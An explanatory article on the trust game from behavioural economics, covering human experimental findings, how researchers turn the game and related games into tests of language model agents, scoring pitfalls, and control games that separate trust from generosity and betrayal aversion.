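# The Trust Game as a Test of AI Agents' Social Behaviour

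## The trust game and why AI agents are made to play it

The trust game is a two-player experiment from behavioural economics. One player, the sender, decides how much of a sum of money to pass to a stranger, the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled money to give back. Economists have used the game since the 1990s to measure trust by what people do with money instead of what they say in questionnaires. In the past few years, researchers have also had language models play it. These are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model gets the rules in writing, takes one of the two roles and answers with an amount. A model with a role and a choice to make is called a language model agent.

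### The rules and the selfish prediction

The sender starts with an endowment E, usually $10, and sends an amount s, which can be anything from nothing to all of E. The receiver gets 3s and returns an amount r, anything from nothing to all of 3s. Then the game is over, and the players hold:

- sender: E − s + r
- receiver: 3s − r, plus any endowment of the receiver's own

(Many papers call the sender the trustor or investor, and the receiver the trustee.)

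Each dollar the sender passes on adds two dollars to the pair's combined holdings, and r only determines how the money is divided. Whether the sender gains depends on the return share, q = r/(3s). The sender ends with E + s(3q − 1), which is a gain only when q exceeds one third and breaks even at exactly one third. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, use the return share as their measure of trustworthiness because it does not depend on the size of the transfer.

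EconPort's *Investment Game*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics, sets out the standard prediction for self-interested players. The prediction comes from backward induction, which means working out the best play from the last move to the first. The receiver moves last and there is no further round, so returning money brings the receiver no later benefit. A receiver who cares only about money therefore returns nothing, whatever s was. The sender expects r to be zero, which would leave the sender with E − s. That amount is largest when s is zero, so the sender keeps the $10. This outcome is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better at any stage by choosing differently. If each player started with $10, each leaves with $10, but a full transfer and a return of $20 would have left each with $20.

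Selfishness alone implies that the receiver will return nothing, but the prediction that the sender will send nothing also requires the sender to believe that the receiver is selfish. A selfish sender who expected a constant return share above one third would maximise expected earnings by sending everything. Because the first move depends on this belief, it may measure trust, though people also send money for other reasons, such as generosity.

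### What people do

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed the original experiment to remove the ordinary reasons a selfish person might have for sending money. Partners were anonymous and played once, so nobody could build a reputation. They could not sign a contract beforehand or punish each other afterwards. The procedure was double-blind, so not even the experimenters could connect a decision with a person.

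Thirty of the 32 senders sent money, although selfish senders should have kept their $10. The average over all 32 was $5.16. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that five people sent all $10, six sent $5, and the other 19 who sent anything sent between $1 and $8.

Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. The average sender lost about 50 cents. Oddly, even those who sent $10 came out ahead on average, getting back $10.20. Those who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17, so the losses fell on people who had sent other amounts. The $10 and $5 groups had only five and six people, so this pattern is weak evidence.

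In a second treatment, Berg and colleagues showed 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. Senders sent about as much as before, $5.36 on average, but receivers returned more, $6.46 on average, so senders gained an average of $1.10. The rise in returns was only marginally significant. The result is still relevant to AI agents because language models' training text presumably includes many published accounts of how people play this game.

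The usual human baseline comes from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed on about 50 per cent of their endowment, and receivers returned about 37 per cent of the tripled amount. At these rates, a sender with $10 sends $5, and the receiver gets $15 and returns $5.55. The sender ends with $10.55, gaining 55 cents of the $10 that tripling added, while the receiver gains the other $9.45.

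So trust barely pays. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a 2003 survey in which the economist Colin Camerer reached much the same view, that the return to trust is "around zero".

Results vary considerably around these averages. Johnson and Mislin found that people send different amounts when their counterpart is simulated, and that the return share depends on the multiplier, on whether the participants are students and on whether they play both roles. In the two experiments of *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, senders passed on only 29 and 38 per cent of their endowment, and receivers returned 60 and 47 per cent of what the sender had given up, so senders lost on average. One possible reason for the low returns is that these receivers had no endowment of their own. *The determinants of trust*, which used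 large representative samples from six countries, found that senders passed on six units out of ten. A model that sends $3 and a model that sends $6 are therefore both close to the average of some human group, and whether either is "more trusting than people" depends on which people it is compared with.

### Two related games

Researchers often run two other games alongside the trust game. One is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who cannot respond. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but people give about 28 per cent of the stake on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability*. Because the giver can get nothing back, the game measures giving that does not depend on trust. In some versions the experimenter triples the gift, so the only difference from the trust game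 is that the second player cannot return any money.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a common set of payoffs. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play once (the match with the return share in the trust game is a coincidence).

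The receiver in a trust game is like a player in the prisoner's dilemma, since keeping the money always pays more. The sender's position is different, because sending money is a mistake only if the receiver returns too little.

### Why researchers give the game to AI agents

The practical reason is that AI agents have begun to handle other people's money. In October 2026 the American retailer Walmart announced that agents could shop for its customers, who can either approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a spending limit (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026). Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside agents. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions for them.

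In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave agents much more freedom. For a week, agents running on its Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, with no human approval once bargaining had begun. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer, where the median price was $12. The employees did not notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. The models differed in bargaining skill, which is not the same as trust or honesty. But if people cannot tell from the results how their agent has dealt for them, there is a case for measuring its conduct beforehand, in a setting that allows the right comparison.

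Yan and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that delegating a task to an AI system has the structure of a trust game. Someone who asks a model for a literature review is the sender, investing time and risking citing papers that do not exist, and the model is the receiver. The analogy is somewhat loose, because a model that invents a reference gains nothing comparable to the money a receiver can keep, and it may have failed through lack of ability. Yan and colleagues themselves note that trust in AI depends mainly on perceived ability and reliability, and less on honesty and goodwill. The game fits better where an agent can gain at another party's expense, as a purchasing or negotiating agent can on its owner's behalf.

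The game also has methodological advantages. Its payoffs are exact, so researchers don't have to judge whether a piece of text sounds trusting, and human results are available for comparison. Researchers can also compare a model's choices with what it has said. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three openly available models how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount a person sends. They then had the same models play the sender in the role of 50 invented people. The amounts sent often did not match the predictions. In one condition, the ranking of age groups in a model's play was the exact reverse of the ranking it had predicted. Explaining the rules before asking for the predictions did not make them more consistent with the play.

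Most of those predictions concerned the invented people. Mannekote and colleagues also had models forecast their own moves in character over several rounds, and accuracy tended to fall the further ahead they forecast. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to learn how an agent will behave by asking it, though the models were fairly small ones from 2024.

### Simulating people and assessing models

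Studies in which language models play economic games have two aims, and readers can easily confuse results that serve one with results that serve the other.

Some researchers use AI agents as substitutes for human subjects, because simulated participants are available in numbers that human studies can hardly match. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Various models then played the sender as each of these people. Xie and colleagues compared the transfers with those of human senders, who had sent $5.97 on average, and concluded that GPT-4's behaviour was close enough to make simulation feasible, although most of its personas sent more than the human average. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026)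 continues this line of work. Since the aim of a simulation is to reproduce what people do, a model that is kinder than people is inaccurate.

Other researchers study the models themselves. Affonso tested 25 of them, from seven developers, on 38 games, because companies deploy such models to negotiate and buy for others. Scores on Affonso's index of trust ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the human baseline in between. That baseline is a point of reference and need not be a target. Undergraduates in Minnesota handed half their money to a stranger in 1995, but it is hard to see why anyone should want a purchasing agent to do the same with its owner's money.

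In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) score the two aims differently. When a model simulates people, they measure how far its spread of choices is from the human spread. When it acts on its "own behalf", they count how often it beats human players in a contest to guess closest to two thirds of the group's average guess. They also found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people differ. This is a serious fault in a simulation, because a model that sent $5 every time would match the human average almost perfectly but miss everyone who sends nothing or everything. The same uniformity might be welcome in an agent that acts for a customer, since it would make the agent predictable.

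The study by Yan and colleagues shows how these aims can be mixed. They prompt the model to imagine being a behavioural economist, show it the results of five earlier pairs, and ask what fraction the next receiver will return. They feed the answers back over many iterations and treat the resulting distribution as the model's own expectation about trustworthiness. This question is about other players, but they also compared the distribution with the returns that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, chose when it played the receiver itself. The model's distribution predicted those returns slightly better than the human distribution did, with a typical error of 0.119 against 0.127. That difference is a narrow basis for a claim about GPT-4.1's own conduct. Later in the paper they use GPT-4.1 for a different purpose, as a surrogate for the human public.

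Researchers can give a model a persona and still be studying the model itself rather than simulating people. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a shopping agent a description of a consumer and had it discuss headphones with a seller's agent. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Its estimates rose by almost a dollar for each dollar increase in the true figure, compared with about 21 cents when the agent had a secret numerical budget and no description. Although the agent was playing a part, Alavi and Nozari study such agents "as the object of analysis in their own right", because customers who delegate their shopping really do supply such descriptions. Whether a study is a simulation depends on what the researcher uses the results to claim. If a model playing a frugal student sends $2, that is evidence about frugal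 students only if real ones send something similar. It can be evidence about the agent without that match, as long as there is some reason to think the agent would act the same way with a real student's money.

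## How the game is turned into a test

To give the trust game to a language model, researchers have to write a prompt, decide how to interpret the answer and supply another player. This involves choices that rarely arise with human subjects, and some of these choices greatly affect the score.

### One trial from start to finish

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, printed the full prompts for a simulation in which agents play trust games as people from an international survey. A shorter prompt on the same pattern, for a sender in the second of five rounds, might read:

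> You are Player A in a two-player game. You will play five rounds with the same Player B. You start each round with $10 and may send Player B any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. Player B receives three times what you send, then decides how much of it to return to you. Round 1: you sent $5. Player B received $15 and returned $6. This is round 2. Answer with a JSON object containing a one-sentence "reason" and a whole-number "amount".

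The prompt contains the role, the rules and the history. A model usually starts each request with no record of the previous one, so if the researcher's program leaves out round 1, the model cannot react to it. The last line is for the program, because JSON is a text format that software can read reliably.

Suppose the model gives a reason and the amount 6. The program extracts the number, checks that it is a whole number from 0 to 10, triples it and passes $18 to the receiver, which may be another model or a few lines of code. If the receiver returns $7, the sender ends the round with $10 − $6 + $7 = $11. The researcher can score the share of the endowment sent, which rose from 50 per cent in round 1 to 60 per cent; the share returned, which fell slightly from 40 per cent to 39 per cent (7/18); or the sender's payoff, which was $11 in both rounds.

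A model may also answer with $12, or with a paragraph and no number. Mannekote and colleagues search the text with pattern-matching rules and check what they find against a fixed template. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues cleared the conversation and asked again after an unusable answer. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program gives the model one more try and records a defection if that fails too. This keeps the match going, but it makes a model that is bad at formatting look uncooperative. If 20 runs of the prompt above produce $6 twelve times, $5 seven times and one unreadable answer, the average transfer is $5.63 when the researcher drops the bad answer and $5.35 when the program counts it as zero.

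Researchers repeat the trial because a model's output is partly random. The amount of randomness depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time. Mannekote and colleagues used 0.05 to make their results easy to reproduce, while *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* used 0.3 and ran each condition 30 times. Thirty runs of one prompt are not much like thirty people, though, because they all come from one model and their spread depends partly on the temperature. Adding personas does not solve this. When Guan and colleagues increased the number of agents, the gap between younger and older senders became clearer and the confidence intervals narrowed. This gave a more precise measurement of the model's behaviour, but it does not show that young and old people differ by that amount.

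### Asking for a reason

Guan and colleagues ask the model for its reason before the amount, so it has already written its explanation when it states its decision. Dvorak and colleagues tell ChatGPT not to explain its answer, and ask for a justification only after it has decided. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) asks only for a dollar amount.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can greatly change how it plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four openly available models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. Against a copy of itself, Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when the prompt asked for a one-word answer, but defected almost every time when the prompt told it to think step by step first.

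A valid number can also come with confused reasoning. In one forecast from Mannekote and colleagues, a model playing a character plans to send nothing to a receiver who never returns more than $1. The choice is sensible, but the model's explanation wrongly describes the receiver as returning exactly what they get. An automatic scorer would still record the zero as a good decision.

Even a sample answer in the prompt may affect how much an agent sends. Guan and colleagues' prompt for the sender ends with an example amount of $5, while their dictator-game prompt uses $3. They report that agents sent more in the trust game and attribute this to the hope of a return. They may be right, but a model that chose amounts closer to the example would also send more in the trust game.

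### Persona, goal and names

Many prompts open with a persona. One of Guan and colleagues' profiles describes a 60-year-old woman in Andorra, born in Spain, who works in sales and considers herself lower middle class. In both of the models they compared, agents with more education or a higher social class sent more money, but one model sent more overall than the other. The amount therefore reflects both the model's associations with such a person and how much that model tends to send in general. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* found that presenting the same persona as prose, a list or a table shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points.

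Researchers who leave out the persona aim to observe the model's own behaviour, but they differ in what they count as leaving it out. Dvorak and colleagues' "nonpersonalized" prompt still began with an instruction for ChatGPT to pretend to be a person.

Unlike the sample prompt above, many real prompts tell the model what to aim for. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* instructs models to choose only to maximise their total points, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tell theirs to maximise their own cumulative payoff. If a model then defects, its choice could equally reflect obedience or selfishness. Cooperation is harder to interpret, because it may be a good long-term strategy or a failure to follow the instruction. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's one-word condition, three of the four models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, although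 the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing that statement did not change the results.

The names of the options may affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. Its training data presumably includes a lot of text about a game whose moves are "Cooperate" and "Defect", and it may repeat that text instead of working out what to do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore calls the moves Blue and Yellow. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the names to Circle and Square, the larger models went from cooperating consistently to mixing cooperation and defection.

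Trust-game prompts can bias the result in other ways. In some versions from *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, the partner promises to repay the full amount plus 10 per cent interest after a week or a month. This is closer to a loan than to the original experiment, in which the receiver promised nothing, and a model may send more simply because of the promise.

### When the game ends

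The designer of a repeated game also has to decide what to tell the model about when the game ends. A selfish player who knows which round is last has a reason to defect in that round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. This argument does not apply if each round might be followed by another. Some of the models that Affonso tested cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, which was the last.

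Other models respond to the end of the game only in a general way. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (a measure of its size) cooperated more when the game ended at a random point than when the last round was known. The difference ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 tokens, the game's currency, depending on the temperature. But the model neither defected in the known last round, as a selfish player would, nor partly cut back, as people do. Smaller models played the same way in both versions. According to the paper, the larger model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and was not reasoning back from the end.

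A random ending may also change how long the game lasts, which could itself affect cooperation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) controls for this by comparing random and fixed endings with the same expected number of rounds.

The right prediction for a model's play depends on the information given to the model, even if the program runs differently. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged models against the prediction for a game with a known end, which is defection in every round. The program always stopped after 15 rounds, but the prompts never gave that number. The models still cooperated at rates of about 0.9 in the final rounds. The corrected version no longer treats this as a departure from equilibrium play, since players who expect the game to continue can reasonably cooperate.

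A model that is told how likely the game is to end may not use that information. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a tournament in which each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Google's Gemini considered the game's likely length in 146 of 148 written explanations, and OpenAI's model did so in 3 of 10, a very small sample. In one explanation, the OpenAI model mentioned the 75 per cent chance and then decided to keep cooperating to build trust.

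### The other player

The simplest opponent is a fixed strategy. Researchers often use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* uses tit-for-tat as well as a player that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random.

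With a fixed opponent, every model faces the same partner and the researcher can work out the best reply, which may not look like trust. Mannekote and colleagues use receivers that return whatever they get, up to a limit of $1, $3 or $5. Against the $5 receiver, the best whole-dollar transfer is $2, which becomes $6 and brings back $5. Sending all $10 also brings back $5. A sender that worked this out would cut its transfers to $2, and a researcher who took the fall as a loss of trust would be penalising the sender for finding the best reply.

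Another common opponent is a copy of the same model. The resulting cooperation rate describes the pair, and may not hold when the model plays a different partner. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's one-word condition, the three larger models cooperated in every round with their copies and with each other. But each of them ended up in almost continuous mutual defection when paired with the smaller Llama-3-8B, which defected from the start or soon after.

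Human opponents' opinions about AI can affect how they play. Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT might make one player's decision. In their trust game, both players started with five units of money. The sender chose only whether to send two units, which became six, and the receiver could return any part of the six. When a human made the receiver's decision, 74 per cent of senders sent the money, compared with 62 per cent when ChatGPT made it. Human receivers returned an average of 2.55 units when a human had decided to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's choices affected a real person's earnings, so receivers were giving less to another human because a machine had decided for that person.

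The senders' caution made sense, because ChatGPT often sent money but returned little. Participants could not have learned this from playing, however, since they got no feedback between games. When they did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, even though participants who could secretly delegate to ChatGPT did so for 55 per cent of the sender's decisions. An agent's results against human players may therefore depend on whether the researcher tells them it is an AI.

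Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, so attitudes may well have changed since, and their experiment had no repeated play with feedback. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and, more surprisingly, less with agents set up to be cooperative. Players in that experiment exchanged messages before each choice, so they had more information about their partner than a label.

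### Scores for behaviour and scores for payoff

The amount an agent sends or returns describes its behaviour but has no right answer, so sending $7 is not better than sending $3. Total payoff ranks agents by how much they earn for themselves. The two kinds of score can conflict because a receiver in a one-shot game earns the most by returning nothing, which is also the least trustworthy choice.

An agent's payoff also depends on its opponents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* uses four fixed opponents and the same payoffs as Affonso (5, 3, 1 and 0). Over ten rounds with each opponent, an agent that always defects would average 2.6 points a round, compared with about 2.3 for tit-for-tat and about 1.9 for an agent that always cooperates. Constant defection scores highest because three of the four opponents never react to it. Against tit-for-tat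 alone, it earns 1.4 a round, while cooperation earns 3.

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a payoff score of this kind in *Interactive Benchmarks*. They call one of their tests the "Trust Game", but it is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random end, and nobody sends or returns money. In each round, two models get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

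After each round the match continues with probability δ, which the prompt gives along with an instruction to maximise expected payoff. If both players always cooperate, each can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

Suppose one player is playing grim trigger. If the other defects, it takes 3 in that round and can get no more than 0 in any later round, so defecting brings at most 3. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. (This threshold is unrelated to the break-even return share, which is also one third.) With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs above, the same calculation gives a threshold of one half.

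Yue and colleagues also varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95, always far above the threshold. Permanent retaliation could thus have sustained cooperation in every version, though mutual defection throughout is an equilibrium as well. They played six models against one another and added two simple rules for comparison. The highest and lowest scores among the models, with the two rules, were:

| Player | Average payoff per round |
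|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 1.867 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.836 |
| Grim trigger | 1.811 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.782 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1.648 |

Only the top two models beat both rules. This is informative as a measure of skill, because the other four failed to beat at least one rule that a programmer can write in a couple of lines.

The table ranks models by the points they earned, not by trustworthiness, though the test's name could easily suggest otherwise. Qwen3-max came first, but a model can earn points either by cooperating with a cooperative partner or by exploiting one. A player can earn 12 points from six rounds of mutual cooperation, or from four rounds of defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating, followed by two rounds of mutual defection. The partner ends with 12 points in the first case and −4 in the second.

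The payoff score can fail to distinguish models that behave differently. Yue and colleagues print a sample record of ten matches between Gemini and DeepSeek, with δ at 0.8. Gemini opened with cooperation every time. DeepSeek opened with defection in five matches, and the two never cooperated in the same round of those matches. In the other five they cooperated throughout. Each model earned exactly 70 points over the ten matches, even though only DeepSeek ever defected first.

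Yue and colleagues recognise that payoff is not enough, so they also report how often each model cooperates and how often it "betrays", meaning that it defects just after its opponent has cooperated. This helps, but the betrayal measure cannot count a first-round defection. In the first match of the sample record, DeepSeek defected first and then cooperated, while Gemini cooperated first and defected from then on, so only Gemini counts as a betrayer. The payoff ranking also changed noticeably when Yue and colleagues varied δ.

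When researchers train an agent on payoff alone, how much it trusts depends on the average return. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) trained simple programs, not language models, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn more. Each program played the sender for 20,000 trials and could send any share of its endowment, from none to all, in steps of a tenth. In one setup, the receiver returned half of the tripled money with probability one half and otherwise kept everything. The average return was 25 per cent of the tripled money, less than the third needed to break even, and the programs learned to send nothing. In another, the receiver returned all of it half the time, for an average of 50 per cent, and the same algorithm learned to send everything.

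## What the amount sent measures

The programs that Nobandegani and colleagues trained sent money only because enough of it came back. People may also send money because they want the stranger to have it, like a gamble, or feel that keeping everything would be rude. Others may think the odds are good and still hold back, because being cheated feels worse than losing a bet. All of these motives can affect the amount sent, so a transfer of $6 does not by itself show that the sender trusted anyone.

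Economists separate the motives with control games, which keep the sender's choices as close as possible to those in the trust game but remove one feature, such as the receiver's ability to return money. If people then send less, that feature was one of their reasons for sending. Experiments on language models need these controls at least as much as experiments on people do, because developers train the models to be helpful, and a helpful player might send money without any expectation about what the receiver will do.

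### Giving when nothing can come back

The simplest control is a dictator game in which the experimenter triples the gift. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, gave both players $10 and had 32 pairs play the trust game and another 30 play the dictator game, where the second player had no decision to make. Senders gave $5.97 on average in the trust game and $3.63 in the dictator game. The difference of $2.34, about 40 per cent of the amount sent in the trust game, is the part that depended on the receiver being able to send money back.

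Thirteen of the 32 senders in the trust game sent all $10, compared with four of the 30 dictators in the control game. But 19 of the dictators gave something, even though they knew they would get nothing back. Without the control, all 19 would have appeared to trust their partner.

Cox defines trust as sending more than one would if the receiver were going to return nothing. Someone who would give a stranger $4 and sends $4 in the trust game has not trusted the stranger in this sense. If the same person sends $7, they are risking the extra $3 because they believe some of the money will come back.

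The result for senders has held up outside the university laboratory. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, found it again among online workers, and so did Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, with Americans recruited through the website Prolific. (Cox also designed a control for the receiver, which has fared less well.)

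Two referees of Cox's paper objected to the subtraction. One pointed out that a sender who gets nothing back may feel betrayed, a risk a dictator does not face. If senders anticipate that feeling, they will send less in the trust game, and the subtraction will understate how much they send in hope of a return. Cox accepts this and replies that it only makes the test conservative. The other referee doubted that people have the same preferences in both games, since each game might lead them to apply a different rule about what is fair. This objection is more serious, because if it is right, the $3.63 does not measure how generous the trust-game senders were. It may apply especially to language models, whose choices depend so much on wording.

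### What senders expect to get back

Cox compared different groups of people, whereas Ashraf et al. had each of their 359 students, in Russia, South Africa and the United States, play both the trust game and the tripled dictator game. They also asked the senders how much they expected back. On average, people sent 45 out of 100 currency units in the trust game and 24 in the tripled dictator game. The difference of 21 units is 47 per cent of the amount sent in the trust game, not far from Cox's figure.

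However, 24 of the roughly 180 senders sent less in the trust game than they had given as dictators, so subtracting one amount from the other would make their trust negative. Ashraf et al. therefore use regressions instead to estimate how much of the variation in transfers each factor explains. Demographic details, attitudes to trust and attitudes to risk together explained 15 per cent. Adding the return share that the sender expected raised this to 58 per cent, adding dictator giving instead raised it to only 31 per cent, and adding both raised it to 62 per cent. A sender who expected a return share ten percentage points higher sent about ten units more, and one who had given ten units more as a dictator sent about four more.

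To measure attitude to risk, Ashraf et al. had people choose between a sure amount and an even chance of winning 300 units. Those who refused more of the gambles did not send detectably less.

Expectations matter a great deal, but most of these senders were not trying to make a profit. Of the 159 who sent anything and said what they expected, 36 per cent expected to come out ahead, 26 per cent to break even and 38 per cent to lose money. The expected return can still matter to someone who expects a loss. A person who sends $5 and expects $4 back is paying $1 so that a stranger can have $11, and might well send less if the expected return were only $1.

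The link between what people expected back and what they sent is a correlation, though, and nobody was paid for an accurate forecast. People who had decided to send a lot may have overstated the return they expected to justify it. The order of the games also mattered. People who played the dictator games first sent 37 units in the trust game, compared with 52 for those who started with the trust game. The same order effect could arise if a researcher gives a language model both games in one conversation. The researcher can avoid it by starting a new conversation for each game, which isn't possible with people.

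### Losing to a person and losing to chance

Sending money is a gamble that depends on another person's choice. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked whether this dependence on a person matters. In their trust game, if the sender played safe, both players got $10. If the sender took the risk, the receiver could either give both players $15 or keep $22 and leave the sender with $8.

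The experimenters asked senders for a minimum acceptable probability, meaning how likely the even split would have to be before they would take the risk, instead of a yes or no. Senders had a reason to answer truthfully, because the experimenters compared the answer with the actual proportion of receivers who chose the even split. If that proportion was at least as high as the sender's minimum, the game went ahead. Otherwise the sender got the safe $10.

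For a sender who cares only about average earnings, the minimum p solves

10 = 15p + 8(1 − p),

which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The control is the same game, except that a draw from an urn replaces the receiver's decision. The second player still gets $10, $15 or $22 but has no choice to make. A third group faced the same gamble with no second player. The average minimum was 0.54 in the trust game, 0.32 in the control and 0.37 in the gamble with no second player.

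People therefore wanted much better odds from a person than from an urn. The presence of a second player who gains or loses money does not explain this, because the last two figures do not differ significantly. Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain it by betrayal aversion, which means that a loss hurts more when somebody chose to inflict it. If each dollar counts equally, a sender with a minimum of 0.32 treats the bad outcome as worth about $7.65, close to the actual $8, while a sender with a minimum of 0.54 treats it as worth about $4.13. By this rough calculation, betrayal makes the bad outcome worth about $3.50 less to the average sender.

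The experiment cannot rule out other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control or of having to judge a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge this but favour betrayal aversion as the explanation. They cite experiments in which employers paid to punish employees who had let them down, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

### Trusting when the odds are bad

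Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, got the opposite result. They gave students at Cornell University $5 each to keep or hand to a stranger. If a student handed it over, it became $20, and the stranger could return $10 or keep everything. The researchers told one group, truthfully, that the chance of getting $10 back was 46 per cent. The same students also decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn, with the same chance of getting $10.

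At those odds the risky option is worth $4.60 on average, so a sender who cares only about money should keep the $5. Only 29 per cent of students took the bet, but 54 per cent handed their money to the stranger.

In a second group the chance was 80 per cent, and the gap disappeared, with 78 per cent taking the bet and 70 per cent trusting the stranger. Better odds raised betting by 49 percentage points but trusting by only 16, and the increase in trusting was not statistically significant. With only 75 students across the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The difference between the two increases was significant, however, which is evidence that the odds matter less when the bet is on a person.

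This is hard to reconcile with Ashraf et al., who found that expectations explained most of the variation. Fetchenhauer and Dunning set the odds themselves, which avoided the problem of people adjusting their stated beliefs to fit their choices. But their sample was much smaller, and senders could only give everything or nothing.

Generosity appears to explain little of people's preference for the stranger over the urn, even though the urn pays nobody else. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite a further experiment in which 57 per cent of participants trusted a stranger but only 25 per cent accepted an equivalent coin flip. When the coin flip also paid another participant what the stranger would have received, the figure rose only to 28 per cent.

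Fetchenhauer and Dunning think Bohnet and Zeckhauser's senders were reluctant to trust people because of how the question was asked. Naming a minimum probability lets people set conditions before they get involved with anyone. When they choose directly whether to trust a particular stranger, they can't set conditions first, and refusing amounts to telling that person that they look untrustworthy. In another of their experiments, over 60 per cent of participants trusted a partner whom the experimenters had already assigned, but only about 35 per cent did so when they would be assigned a partner only if they handed over the money.

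The payoffs also differed. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's receivers got $10 if the sender played safe, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning's got nothing, so refusing to trust may have seemed meaner in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's study. They cite other data against this explanation but consider it worth pursuing. *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions* (Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues, 2019) varied the payoffs in two studies with 839 participants and found no sign that betrayal aversion guided decisions. Researchers still disagree about whether betrayal aversion affects ordinary trust decisions.

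In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that people trust because they believe they should. They do not deny that self-interest plays some part, but argue that people treat the decision mainly as a matter of morality, manners and social obligation, and attend more to what their action expresses than to what it will earn them. As evidence, they cite the difference between people's behaviour in the trust game and in the prisoner's dilemma.

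No single control game isolates a felt duty to trust. The evidence for one is that, after the other controls, people still prefer trusting a person to taking an equivalent gamble, even when the odds are poor and the gamble would also benefit someone else. Such a duty would make the amount a language model sends harder to interpret, because the model could have learned from its training text that decent people give strangers the benefit of the doubt, and could send money on that basis without forming any expectation about the receiver.

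### The study that brought these controls to language models

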